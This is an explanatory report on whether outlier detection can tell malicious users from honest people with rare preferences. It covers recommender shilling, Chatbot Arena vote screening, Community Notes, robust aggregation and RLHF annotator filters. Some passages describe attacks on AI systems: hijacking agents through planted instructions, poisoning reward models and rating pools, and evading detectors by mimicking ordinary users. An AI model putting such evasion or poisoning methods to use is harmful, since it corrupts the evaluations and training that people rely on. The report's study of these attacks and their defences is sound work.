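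Shortly after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. Five of the 1,200 people on his final list were hijackers. The list contained about one in 250,000 Americans but five of the 19 hijackers, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 66,000. Hindsight surely inflated that figure, since Asher knew who had carried out the attacks and how. Even with a ratio that high, each person on the list had only a 0.4% chance of being a terrorist, because there were so few terrorists to find.

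Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, answered Jonas and Harper before a US Senate committee. Taipale accepted the arithmetic for a single test of the whole population, giving an example with about 100 false positives for every terrorist. But Taipale argued that real systems start with a higher-risk group, screen it with inexpensive tests, and save the more accurate and expensive tests for the people who remain. Taipale also argued that these systems can look for preparatory acts, such as identity theft and buying weapons, which are much more common than attacks, and that a match should lead only to further investigation.

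In the odds formula, starting with a high-risk group raises the initial odds, and each test multiplies them again. This answers the arithmetic objection well, provided that each test adds new information. Taipale's case for combining models assumes that they are independent. The evidence for screening in stages came from research models, and Taipale said that real systems needed more study. Harper (2007) replied in written answers to the committee that secrecy made it hard to tell whether the government's programs worked at all.

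Taipale's examples also give little support to outlier detection. Sharing a frequent flyer number with a known terrorist is suspicious because it links someone to that terrorist, regardless of how rare it is to share such numbers.

### When rarity is useful

The same detector is much more precise where malicious users are common. Its precision would be 45% if 1% of users were malicious and 90% if 10% were. A service might therefore use it only on accounts that other people have reported for abuse. These figures would apply there only if the likelihood ratio stayed at 80 within that group, and it would fall if people tend to report honest users for being odd.

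Knowing what an attack looks like also helps. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) searched 370 million emails at a large organization for messages designed to trick particular employees into giving up their passwords. They first worked out which features such attacks have, then scored emails by how unusual they were on those features alone. The system caught six known campaigns that had succeeded, missed one, and caught nine more that had failed.

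Ho and colleagues limited their system to ten alerts a day, and its false positive rate was 0.004%. Across 370 million emails, that rate amounts to about 14,800 false alerts, nearly a thousand for each of the 15 known campaigns the system caught. The organization could tolerate this because a false alert took up a little of an analyst's time and did not affect the sender.

A weak signal can be useful for deciding what to check first. On the million-user service, staff who can check 1,000 accounts would find about one malicious user if they chose at random and 74 if they chose from the flagged accounts. Yang and colleagues likewise found that rare patterns of alerts could help analysts identify real attacks among many alerts. This usefulness doesn't settle how the service may treat the other 926 flagged users, who are not malicious.

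### The missing likelihood ratio

All of this depends on the figure of 80, which is invented. No published study appears to have measured the likelihood ratio of a rare preference profile among users of an AI assistant.

The nearest evidence concerns AI agents that an attacker has hijacked by planting instructions in material the agents read. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) built a detector that ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. At that ratio, a flagged user on the million-user service would have a 0.4% chance of being malicious.

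Published tests can easily hide such a weakness. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. If half the sessions were attacks, a ratio of 4 would yield a precision of 80%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision misleads when test data contain too many attacks. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of these that were hard to tell from attacks, their detector's precision varied from 3.9% to 11.7%. A ratio measured on one service may therefore be wrong for another.

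To measure the ratio for preference profiles, researchers would need to count the rare profiles in a group of users known to be malicious and in another known to be honest. Existing preference datasets can roughly serve as the honest group, but at a base rate of 0.1% they would include only a handful of malicious users, all unlabelled. An AI company could use the accounts it has banned, but these include only the people it caught. If its staff were quicker to suspect unusual users, the measured ratio would be too high. The true ratio could be close to 1, in which case a rare profile would be no evidence of malice. If malicious users take care to look ordinary, the ratio could even be below 1, and a rare profile would be slight evidence that the user is honest.

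## How well has outlier detection caught manipulators on rating platforms?

Recommender systems suggest films, products or news based on what other people liked. Researchers have tried to detect manipulators in them for more than twenty years, so these systems are a good place to look for the likelihood ratio that is missing for AI assistants. In most experiments, the researchers create the fake accounts themselves, which lets them count a detector's mistakes exactly. But they also decide how the fake accounts behave, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

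### Fake accounts and the search for them

In *profile injection*, also called shilling, someone creates fake accounts to promote or demote an item with their ratings. An account that rated only that item would be easy to spot, and it would have little influence because the platform predicts a person's tastes from people with similar ratings. So each fake account also rates other items to pass for a real user.

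A simple detector measures how far a user's ratings deviate from everyone's average:

deviation = (|r₁ − m₁| + |r₂ − m₂| + … + |rₙ − mₙ|) / n

Each r is the user's rating of an item, m is that item's average rating, and n is the number of items she has rated. Someone who gives 5, 2 and 1 stars to films that average 3.5, 4 and 3 has a deviation of about 1.8. Detectors of fake accounts often use a variant that divides each difference between r and m by the item's number of ratings, so disagreement about a film with few ratings counts for more.

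*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in ratings. One pattern might separate people who like action films from people who like romances. PCA gives each user a number for each pattern that shows how closely the user's ratings follow it. Shams and Leith (2023) explain in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* that fake users generated by the same method resemble each other more than they resemble real users, and that their numbers are all close to zero. A PCA detector therefore flags the users whose numbers are closest to zero. A real person whose taste follows none of the main patterns would also have numbers near zero.

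Unsupervised anomaly detectors, such as the isolation forest, need no examples of known fakes. They usually compare users' habits, such as how often they give extreme ratings, how quickly they rate and how popular their choices are, and flag the users with the most unusual combinations.

### What the experiments found

Shams and Leith tested PCA on MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of film ratings by 943 people, to which they added 5% fake users. In the easiest setting, PCA detected 100% of the fakes, and it detected 96% on a larger MovieLens dataset with 6,040 people. But they had set PCA to flag a tenth of all accounts. Only 5% were fake, so at least half of the flagged accounts were honest. When PCA caught every fake, it also flagged about one honest user in twenty.

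PCA did far worse in a more recent experiment. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added 1% fake users to three datasets, using six kinds of attack, and compared PCA with their own detector. The table gives averages over the six attacks.

| Dataset | Recall of PCA | False positive rate of PCA | Recall of SemanticShield | False positive rate of SemanticShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
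| Films (MovieLens 1M) | 21% | 17% | 100% | 0.07% |
| News (MIND) | 34% | 44% | 99.4% | 0.24% |
| Clothing (Amazon) | 26% | 32% | 99.7% | 0.51% |

On the film data, these rates mean that PCA flagged about 13 of 60 fakes and roughly 1,000 of 6,040 honest users. A fake was only 1.3 times as likely as an honest user to be flagged. On the news and clothing data, a fake was about 0.8 times as likely, so a flag from PCA was weak evidence that the user was honest. These rates are averages across attacks. On the film data, PCA caught 53% and 75% of the fakes from two simple attacks, and none from the four that used machine learning.

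Shams and Leith had much better results with PCA on the same film ratings, so its performance clearly varies with the attack and the settings. PCA also isn't typical of all detection methods. Li and colleagues tested another older method, which treats accounts as more suspicious if they are connected to suspicious ones. It caught 95% of the fakes in the film data and flagged 1.6% of honest users.

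SemanticShield first shortlists accounts that are unusually similar to another account or that favour unpopular items. A small language model then uses the titles and descriptions of everything a shortlisted account has chosen to classify the account as real or fake. Li and colleagues trained the model on the same six kinds of attack as in the table, so those results are flattering. But it also caught at least 96% of the fakes from two kinds it was not trained on, again flagging no more than about 0.5% of honest users.

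Someone who loves obscure films could easily end up on SemanticShield's shortlist, and the language model would then have to classify her as genuine to clear her. The low false positive rates suggest that it usually does. Li and colleagues do not break down the remaining errors by taste, so it is unclear whether the honest users it wrongly flagged were mostly people with rare preferences.

All of these figures depend on knowing which users are fake, and a real service doesn't know that. *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques* (2026) tested three detectors without that knowledge, running them on the larger MovieLens dataset with no planted fakes. One was an isolation forest. Another drew a boundary around most users and flagged those outside it. The third was a neural network that compressed each user's record and flagged users whose records it could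 not reconstruct well.

Any two detectors shared only 28% to 44% of the names on their lists of most suspicious users. A combined score flagged 61 people when the researchers set the cut-off at 1% of users, 121 at 2% and 302 at 5%. Nobody can tell from the data whether any of these people was a manipulator, and the researchers recommend the method only for a first screening.

### Grey sheep

Some of the people those detectors flagged were probably what recommender researchers call *grey sheep*, real users whose tastes match hardly anyone else's. A grey sheep may have rated hundreds of films and still get bad recommendations, because the system has no similar people to learn from.

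Researchers look for grey sheep to serve them better, but they use much the same tools as people who look for fakes. *GTMedoids* (Boualaoui, Zellou and Ajallouda, 2026) lists the two main ways to find grey sheep as outlier detection and clustering, which groups users by similarity. The most common measure of a grey sheep is the average deviation given above.

*Identifying Users with Atypical Preferences to Anticipate Inaccurate Recommendations* (Gras, Brun and Boyer, 2015) applied that formula to 821 MovieLens users who had each rated a reasonable number of films. It classed the 6% with the highest deviation, about 50 people, as atypical. A fraud team using the same formula and cut-off would have flagged the same people. The system's predictions were worse for this group, with a median error of 1.26 stars compared with 0.82 for all users.

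The formula was also not very good at finding people with unusual tastes. A quarter of the people it picked out got more accurate recommendations than the median user. Gras and colleagues explain that a strict rater who likes the same films as everyone else, but gives each one a star less, has a high deviation, as does anyone who rates films that divide opinion, whichever side they take.

Their improved measure subtracts each person's own average rating and gives less weight to controversial films. Everyone it picked out had a larger error than the median user, and more than three-quarters were among the quarter of users with the worst recommendations. A service that uses deviation to look for fakes could easily make the same corrections, but they would only make it better at finding people with rare tastes. Half of the users with the very worst recommendations went undetected by every version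 of the measure.

Boualaoui and colleagues used clustering and found more grey sheep: 121 of the 943 users in MovieLens 100K (13%) and 129 of the 1,508 in FilmTrust, another set of film ratings (9%). On FilmTrust, predictions were off by an average of 0.94 points for grey sheep and 0.64 for other users. On MovieLens the gap was small, 0.89 against 0.83. When the researchers used a standard distance measure instead of their own, the counts rose to 142 and 155. The number of grey sheep a service finds therefore depends partly on how it measures them, but on these figures they could easily outnumber the fakes. If 1% of users were fakes in a population like MovieLens, there would be about 13 grey sheep for every fake.

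A service may have reason to ignore such people even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. Gras and colleagues mention several studies in which leaving atypical users out of the training data improved recommendations overall.

### The Chatbot Arena test

The closest thing to a test of outlier detection on users of AI systems comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Since AI developers care about the ranking, someone might vote dishonestly to raise a model's rank. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed a statistical test to detect users who vote unlike everyone else (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

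The test compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. A vote counts as 1 if it favours the model listed second and as 0 if it favours the model listed first. The *p-value* of the vote is

p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

Suppose that 199 of 999 earlier voters preferred the second model. A new vote for that model has a p-value of 200/1,000, or 0.2. A vote for the first model counts as 0, and its p-value is 1 because every earlier vote was at least that high. As the formula is written, only votes for the model listed second can make a user look suspicious.

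One unpopular vote means very little, so the test adds up the evidence over a user's first j votes with a method known as *Fisher's combination test*:

M = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pⱼ)

Small p-values make M large. If the user votes like everyone else, M should rarely fall in the upper tail of a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which has an average of 2j. The system checks each user at five random moments during her first 100 votes, so that manipulators cannot prepare. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at or below a chosen α, it uses α/5 for each check. With α = 0.1, it flags a user if someone who votes like everyone else would have less than a 2% chance of so large an M.

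The threshold is 35.0 after ten votes and 60.4 after twenty. Suppose a user always prefers a second-listed model that only 20% of voters like. Each of her votes adds 3.2 to M. After ten votes she is at 32.2, below the threshold, but after twenty she is at 64.4 and a check would flag her. The calculation doesn't take her reasons into account, so a poet who dislikes the tidy lists that most voters reward would be flagged as quickly as someone paid to cast the same votes.

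Most users would never come close to being flagged. By January 2024 the site had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A user with three votes would have to side with a minority of about 8% every time to be flagged.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They picked 25 anomalous users by hand, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text. The other 25 were chosen at random from users with at least 50 votes and normal-looking questions. The results with α = 0.1 were as follows.

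| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The paper reports a 90% true positive rate, a term that normally means recall. But the method caught 13 of the 25 anomalous users, a recall of 52%. The figure of about 90% is the precision, since 13 of the 14 users it flagged were anomalous. Precision was that high only because half of the users in the test were anomalous. If 1% of users were, the same detector would have a precision of about 12%. Even that estimate is uncertain, because wrongly flagging one of 25 normal users is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 20%.

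A bigger problem is that the 25 anomalous users may not have been manipulators. They typed nonsense, but they may have been bored or careless, and nobody showed that any of them was trying to change the ranking. A competent manipulator would ask sensible questions and so would have counted as normal in this test. The one normal user who was flagged might be a manipulator or someone with rare preferences, or the flag might be due to chance.

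It's hard to find out how the platform, now called Arena, screens votes today. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, said in its policy that its method of identifying anomalous users was public. The site has also used commercial bot checks and a daily limit on votes from each internet address, neither of which depends on what a person prefers. Arena (2026) last updated its policy on 30 April, with rules on matters such as how often each model appears. Arena does not appear to have published how many voters it now excludes, or how many of those it excludes by mistake.

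The platform has good reason to worry about a few bad votes. According to the news site The Decoder, researchers found that removing 0.003% of the ratings could change which model ranked first, and they advised platforms to screen ratings for outliers. But when a ranking is that close, a few honest dissenters can also decide which model wins, and screening them out would change the result.

### When fakes look ordinary

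Attackers can imitate ordinary users, which makes detectors that look for deviation fail badly. When Shams and Leith made their fake accounts choose items more like real users do, PCA's detection rate on MovieLens 100K fell from 100% to zero. PCA still flagged a tenth of all accounts, or 99 of the 943 honest users and about 47 fakes. The number of honest users flagged rose from 52 to 99 because the fakes were no longer among the flagged accounts.

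That doubling is due to the fixed quota. A detector with a fixed threshold would keep flagging roughly the same honest users but catch fewer fakes. With either detector, a flag becomes weaker evidence of manipulation as attackers learn to avoid detection. Honest users with unusual tastes can't easily do the same, because they would have to hide what they like and would then get recommendations that don't suit them.

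*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) found the same weakness in a detector trained on deviation from average ratings. In the larger MovieLens dataset, the detector rated a randomly chosen crude fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest user 98% of the time. For fakes that imitated real users, the figure was 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

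They also prove that some of these failures cannot be fixed. Many detectors work from a summary of each account instead of the full record. If the summaries of fake accounts have exactly the same distribution as those of honest users, no such detector can do better than guessing, regardless of its design or how much data it trains on. A preference profile is such a summary, so the same limit applies to any outlier score that a service calculates from one.

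### Accounts that act alike

Swarup and colleagues also looked for accounts whose full lists of rated items were nearly identical, which helped expose the fakes that had fooled the deviation detector. This simple check ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest user 92% to 97% of the time. But it also flagged many honest users, with an average precision of 50% to 57% across thresholds.

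Some checks look for accounts that behave alike rather than accounts that behave unusually. One person running a thousand accounts has to direct them all, so the accounts tend to do similar things. SynchroTrap, a system that researchers described in 2014 and used at Facebook, grouped accounts that repeatedly took the same actions at about the same time.

This method is least likely to flag a person whose tastes match nobody else's. It is more likely to wrongly flag honest users who act together, such as members of a fan club or a congregation who all follow the same link on the same evening. A service can reduce that risk by flagging accounts only after they have acted together many times, since fan club members have less reason to do so week after week than people running fake accounts.

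An account's history can be useful too, and it is harder to fake than words. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two ways of finding bots, or automated accounts, among 2,432 Twitter accounts. One used the text of profiles and posts, and the other used details such as the account's age, its numbers of followers and posts, and how much of the profile was filled in. The history-based detector ranked a random bot above a random human 97.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the text-based one. In a test on 730 accounts, the history-based detector wrongly flagged 14 of 416 humans (3.4%) and missed 37 of 314 bots (11.8%).

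Katyal also made the bots' posts more like human ones in features such as links and hashtags. The text-based detector got worse, while the other detector was unaffected because it doesn't use the posts. But Katyal didn't use a language model to rewrite the posts, and the data are from 2017 and 2018.

The history-based detector would probably make more mistakes on ordinary people. Nearly half of the humans in the data had Twitter's verification badge, which at the time went mostly to prominent accounts, compared with about 1% of the bots. The human accounts were also almost three years older on average. Reviewers had labeled accounts as bots by looking at their profiles, so the detector may partly have learned what made the reviewers suspicious. It probably wouldn't flag an honest user with strange tastes and a ten-year-old account, but it would be much more likely to mistake one who joined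 last week and has no followers for a bot.

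## Can a system that pools people's votes tell honest dissenters from attackers?

Many systems that pool people's opinions use only the opinions themselves, although an account's age or timing can reveal a manipulator. Suppose 100 people vote on whether an assistant's answer is acceptable, and ten disagree with the other 90. The ten might be attackers trying to distort the result, or sincere people who noticed something the rest missed. If both groups would cast the same votes, a rule that uses only votes must produce the same result for both. Counting the ten votes fully would let attackers influence the result, ignoring them would exclude sincere dissenters, and giving them half weight would do some of both.

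### A limit on accuracy

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, turn this argument into a formula. Let N be the number of users and f the number of attackers, and let each user report an opinion between −Δ and Δ. The system wants the average opinion of the honest users. Suppose that N − f users report −Δ and the other f report Δ. If those f are the attackers, the honest average is −Δ. But the attackers could instead be f of the users who reported −Δ, and then the honest average is

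−Δ + 2fΔ / (N − f)

The reports are identical, so the system has to give one answer for both possibilities. For at least one of them, its answer will be wrong by at least half the gap:

error ≥ fΔ / (N − f)

With 100 users, 10 attackers and opinions from −1 to 1, the error is at least 0.11. With 20 attackers, it is at least 0.25. This minimum also grows in proportion to Δ, which measures how far apart honest people's opinions can be. If honest people all agreed, they could outvote the attackers.

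*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a similar result for training a model. Each participant computes an update to the model from her own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. Let δ be the share of attackers, and let ζ² be the average squared difference between an honest participant's update and the honest average. The paper measures error by the squared slope of the honest participants' average loss, which is zero when training has reached its goal. For any training method, there are cases in which an error at least proportional to δζ² remains, however long training continues.

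Karimireddy and colleagues show a way around this limit. The error can vanish if a single model can fit every honest participant's data at once. A large model can often do this when one person has pictures of cats and another has pictures of dogs, but it cannot when two people want opposite answers to the same question, unless its input also identifies who is asking.

In practice nobody knows how many attackers there are, so designers have to guess, and guessing too high can deprive honest dissenters of influence. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) considers rules that must be exactly right whenever all the honest participants agree. Suppose such a rule has to withstand 20 attackers among 100 people, of whom 80 report 0 and 20 report 1. It must answer 0, since the 20 could all be attackers. If there are no attackers, the true average is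 0.2, and the 20 honest people who reported 1 have had no influence.

### What robust rules do to honest outliers

These are worst cases, and in experiments the outcome depends heavily on the rule used. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits using 20 honest participants who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Averaging the participants' updates gave 98.8% accuracy. Taking the median of each number in the updates, a common defence against attackers, gave 80.4%, because the model learned only the most common digits. A gentler rule called *centered clipping*, which limits how far any participant can pull the result, also gave 98.8%.

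They then had five attackers among 25 participants copy the updates of one honest participant. No filter could identify these attackers by their updates, since an honest participant had sent the same ones. Accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median but only to 91.5% with clipping. Plain averaging reached 92.7%, slightly better than clipping, but it offers no protection against cruder attacks.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) examined which honest participants lose influence when hospitals train a model together. When every hospital counted equally, most of the robust rules reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, which was not always the smallest. In a group of four hospitals with heart patients, it was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 patients, whose influence fell to between 49% and 66% of an equal share. In a group of six with images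 of skin lesions, it was the largest, which held 53% of the images. The median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share and raised that of the smallest centre.

Hospitals that lost influence did not always get a worse model. On the heart data, switching from averaging to the median raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. But when hospitals were weighted by how much data they had, the median gave the Swiss hospital no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 63.0% to 58.8%. Clipping with equal weights barely reduced overall accuracy when nobody attacked. Malkani studied only three small groups of hospitals, so the results may not carry over to millions of individual users.

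### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, lets users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the program pools these ratings to decide which notes to publish. Until March 2022, a majority could get a note published. X, then called Twitter, replaced that rule with a *bridging* algorithm, which selects notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the switch reduced polarization.

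The algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the user's leniency, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The user's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ are positions on a single scale. The algorithm fits all these values to the recorded ratings, and it penalizes large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. So when shared viewpoints can explain a note's support, the algorithm tends to attribute it to them rather than to the note's helpfulness.

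X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks. The table shows two invented notes, with μ set at 0.17 and raters of average leniency.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (iₙ) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Viewpoint (fₙ) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Predicted rating by a user at +0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Predicted rating by a user at −0.8 | 0.59 | −0.21 |
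| Passes both thresholds | Yes | No |

The user at +0.8 likes both notes equally, but only note A appeals to users on both sides. The algorithm predicts that the user at −0.8 will dislike note B, so it does not treat her as a bad rater when she does. Bridging therefore allows for dissent along the scale it has learned.

It has less room for people who often disagree with the final result. According to X's documentation, in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, each rater gets a score of

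(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of her ratings that count for this purpose, mainly those she made early, before she could know the note's fate. Of these, s is the number that matched the final verdict, and h is the number of notes she called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. If her score is below 0.66, a second round of scoring leaves out her ratings. Someone with 20 such ratings needs 14 matches, and approving a single abusive note would wipe out ten of them.

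Suppose a sincere rater agrees with the final verdict 60% of the time and her matches are independent. She has a 38% chance of passing the filter after ten ratings but only about 13% after 100, so more data makes the filter more likely to exclude her.

### When attackers shape the verdict

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. Even when all raters were honest and ratings were as sparse as they are on X, the algorithm left at least 30% to 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. The researchers then added bad raters who marked down any note they thought helpful enough to publish.

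When less than about a tenth of the raters were bad, the filter generally caught them. Once about 12% of raters consistently misbehaved, the filter failed, and every note the algorithm published was unhelpful. The filter compares raters with verdicts that the raters produce, so a large enough group of attackers can shift the verdicts until their own ratings look accurate and honest raters are the ones who disagree with the outcome.

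Attackers who targeted only notes with one viewpoint had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress them all, and other notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate by viewpoint, attackers making up as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. A sudden drop in the number of published notes with one viewpoint might reveal such a campaign, though Truong and colleagues caution that the algorithm often misjudges a note's viewpoint.

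The simulation divides people into two equally sized groups along a single scale. It therefore shows how well the algorithm resists manipulation, but it does not measure harm to a minority or how often the filter drops honest people because they belong to one.

### Minorities off the main scale

The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, addressed that harm when Meta asked where it should introduce its own version of the program. In its *Community Notes* opinion, the Board warned that a single scale may overlook divisions by ethnicity, religion, language or caste. If the majority groups agree on a misleading note about a minority, the algorithm may treat their agreement as a consensus. The Board recommended extreme caution in countries where such divisions drive violence. It based its warning on reasoning, because it had no detailed data on how Meta's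 program treats minorities.

The algorithm's formula shows how this could happen. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on helpfulness works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with k ratings gets

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97)

where r is its average rating after subtracting what μ, leniency and viewpoint explain.

Suppose 100 people rate a note that misrepresents a small religious group. The 90 outsiders find it helpful, and the 10 members do not. If the members are spread evenly along the main scale, viewpoint explains none of their objection. With μ again at 0.17 and raters of average leniency, r is 0.9 − 0.17 = 0.73 and the note's helpfulness is 0.67, far above the threshold of 0.40. It would take 40 objectors to bring it below the threshold. The members' scores as raters also fall because their ratings don't match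 the final verdict.

Small communities have the opposite problem when they want to publish their own notes. If only ten people rate a note, its helpfulness is 0.44 when all ten rate it "helpful" but 0.38 when one rates it "not helpful", so a single objector can block it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that a small language community may not have raters on both sides of the main scale, in which case the bridging rule cannot publish anything. Since late 2025 X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, which should reduce the problem.

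Notes can also lose support after X publishes them. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of 43,782 published notes later disappeared. Once a note was visible, people who had usually disagreed with its author gave it more negative ratings, and people who had usually agreed gave it more positive ones. They estimate that the negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. Those raters may have sincerely disliked the notes or organized to remove them, and their votes would look the same either way.

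Laprevotte proposes tracking support and opposition separately on each side of the main scale. The rule would publish a note if it passed some safeguards and its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X had already published. On 857,256 past notes, it would have published three-quarters of those X published and 35,945 others. Raters from the general population judged these additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. But the proposed rule still assigns everyone to one of two sides, so it would not recognize the religious group in the example either.

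### One reward model for everyone

The shared reward model in ordinary RLHF has a similar problem, because it pools many annotators' choices. Suppose 90% of annotators choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and the other 10% choose A only 10% of the time. Overall, A wins 73% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model then gives A a reward about 1 higher than B's, and an assistant trained to maximize reward will always give A. This suits the majority in 80% of cases and the minority in 10%.

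The minority's votes affect the reward, since the gap would be about 1.4 without them, but they would not change the answer unless the minority made up at least 43% of annotators. If the 10% were attackers voting the same way, the reward model would be exactly the same. Leaving out their votes would protect the assistant from attackers but make the reward model even less accurate for an honest minority.

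*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that collecting more diverse opinions is not enough if training still turns several acceptable answers into one target. Personalized reward models avoid this, but their developers still have to decide which groups' preferences to serve, and attackers can form a group too.

Corrupting training data in this way is called poisoning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe fake users who could teach a system to spread harmful content by approving of it. The share of attackers needed to reverse a result depends on how evenly honest voters are split. If 73% of honest votes favour A, attackers who always choose B must make up almost a third of all voters. If 51% favour A, about 2% is enough. Close contests are therefore easy to manipulate, as on Chatbot Arena. Questions that few people have rated are also easy to manipulate, and these may include questions that matter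 mainly to a minority.

### Rewarding honest answers

One response is to choose a rule that gives people no reason to lie. Suppose five people want an assistant's formality set at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 on a ten-point scale. If the service uses the average, 4.6, the person at 9 can pull the result toward her by claiming to want 10. If it uses the median, 4, exaggerating gains her nothing. But the median would also be 4 if she really wanted 5. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far she is from the others, and this also makes it insensitive to strong minority preferences.

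Rewarding honesty also won't expose everyone with bad intentions, because someone who wants an assistant to help with fraud can report that preference honestly.

Rewarding people for agreeing with others can penalize honest dissent. On Community Notes, raters keep their influence by matching the final verdict. X scores them mostly on early ratings, to stop them from copying a known result, but a dissenter can still protect her score by guessing what others will say and rating the same way. An annotator whose pay depends on agreement has the same incentive to guess.

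### Removing unreliable annotators

Before training a model, companies and researchers often remove annotators whose answers look unreliable. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this removes spammers, who answer carelessly to earn money, or people who disagree. Of the 22 datasets considered, only two kept the answers of known spammers. In one, 123 people judged whether conversations with an AI were harmful, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

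Fleisig and colleagues compared three common filters. Two score people by how much they agree with others. The third, MACE, infers the correct answers from everybody's responses and estimates how often each person gives them. On the workers' survey, assuming that nobody was a spammer is right for 81% of people, and no filter at any setting was more accurate. On the conversations, MACE and one agreement filter were slightly more accurate than that assumption, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average answers away from those of the honest annotators.

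Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than honest people's. In a simulation, spammers who always chose the most common answer got past both agreement filters, because agreeing with the majority made them look reliable. These filters are more likely to remove an honest person who often disagrees than a spammer who has worked out what most people say.

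Inconsistency is also a poor sign of a bad annotator. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared pairs of scores that the same annotator gave when rating similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these pairs, so a strict consistency filter would remove many ordinary people.

Fleisig and colleagues measured the loss of opinions, not the loss of annotators from social minorities. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often these filters mistakenly remove annotators of a particular ethnicity, religion or disability. There is reason to expect that they do so more often for some groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) points out that members of a targeted group may be the only people who recognize a coded insult. If one such member marks a comment as hateful and nine other annotators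 see nothing wrong with it, an agreement filter will treat her correct label as a mistake.

Information about people's groups can help separate honest dissent from random answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority group, who sometimes answered at random. As the groups disagreed on more questions, standard methods increasingly failed to recover the minority's true opinion. The paper's own method, which estimates a separate true answer for each group, recovered most of the minority's opinions and still recognized random answers. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method.

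The method works because it uses each annotator's group membership as well as their answers. But it assumes that honest members of a group agree, so someone who disagrees with her own group can still look unreliable. Its simulated spammers also answered at random. If attackers joined the minority and coordinated their answers, those answers could pass for the group's true opinion, especially where few real members had answered.

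Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other evidence, such as how long people spend on each question and whether they correctly answer test questions that have only one reasonable answer. Honest dissenters should get the test questions right, and careless spammers will often get them wrong. But an attacker who wants to change the result also has good reason to answer them correctly.

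## Why do outlier detectors flag minority groups more often, and can they be corrected?

Annotator filters can remove people for disagreeing with a majority. Outlier detectors can similarly flag members of a smaller social group if their data look different from other people's, even when group membership isn't recorded.

### The effect of group size

In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) simulated two equally sized groups of people, with each person described by two numbers. As they shrank one group relative to the other, its members' outlier scores rose and the detector flagged a larger share of them.

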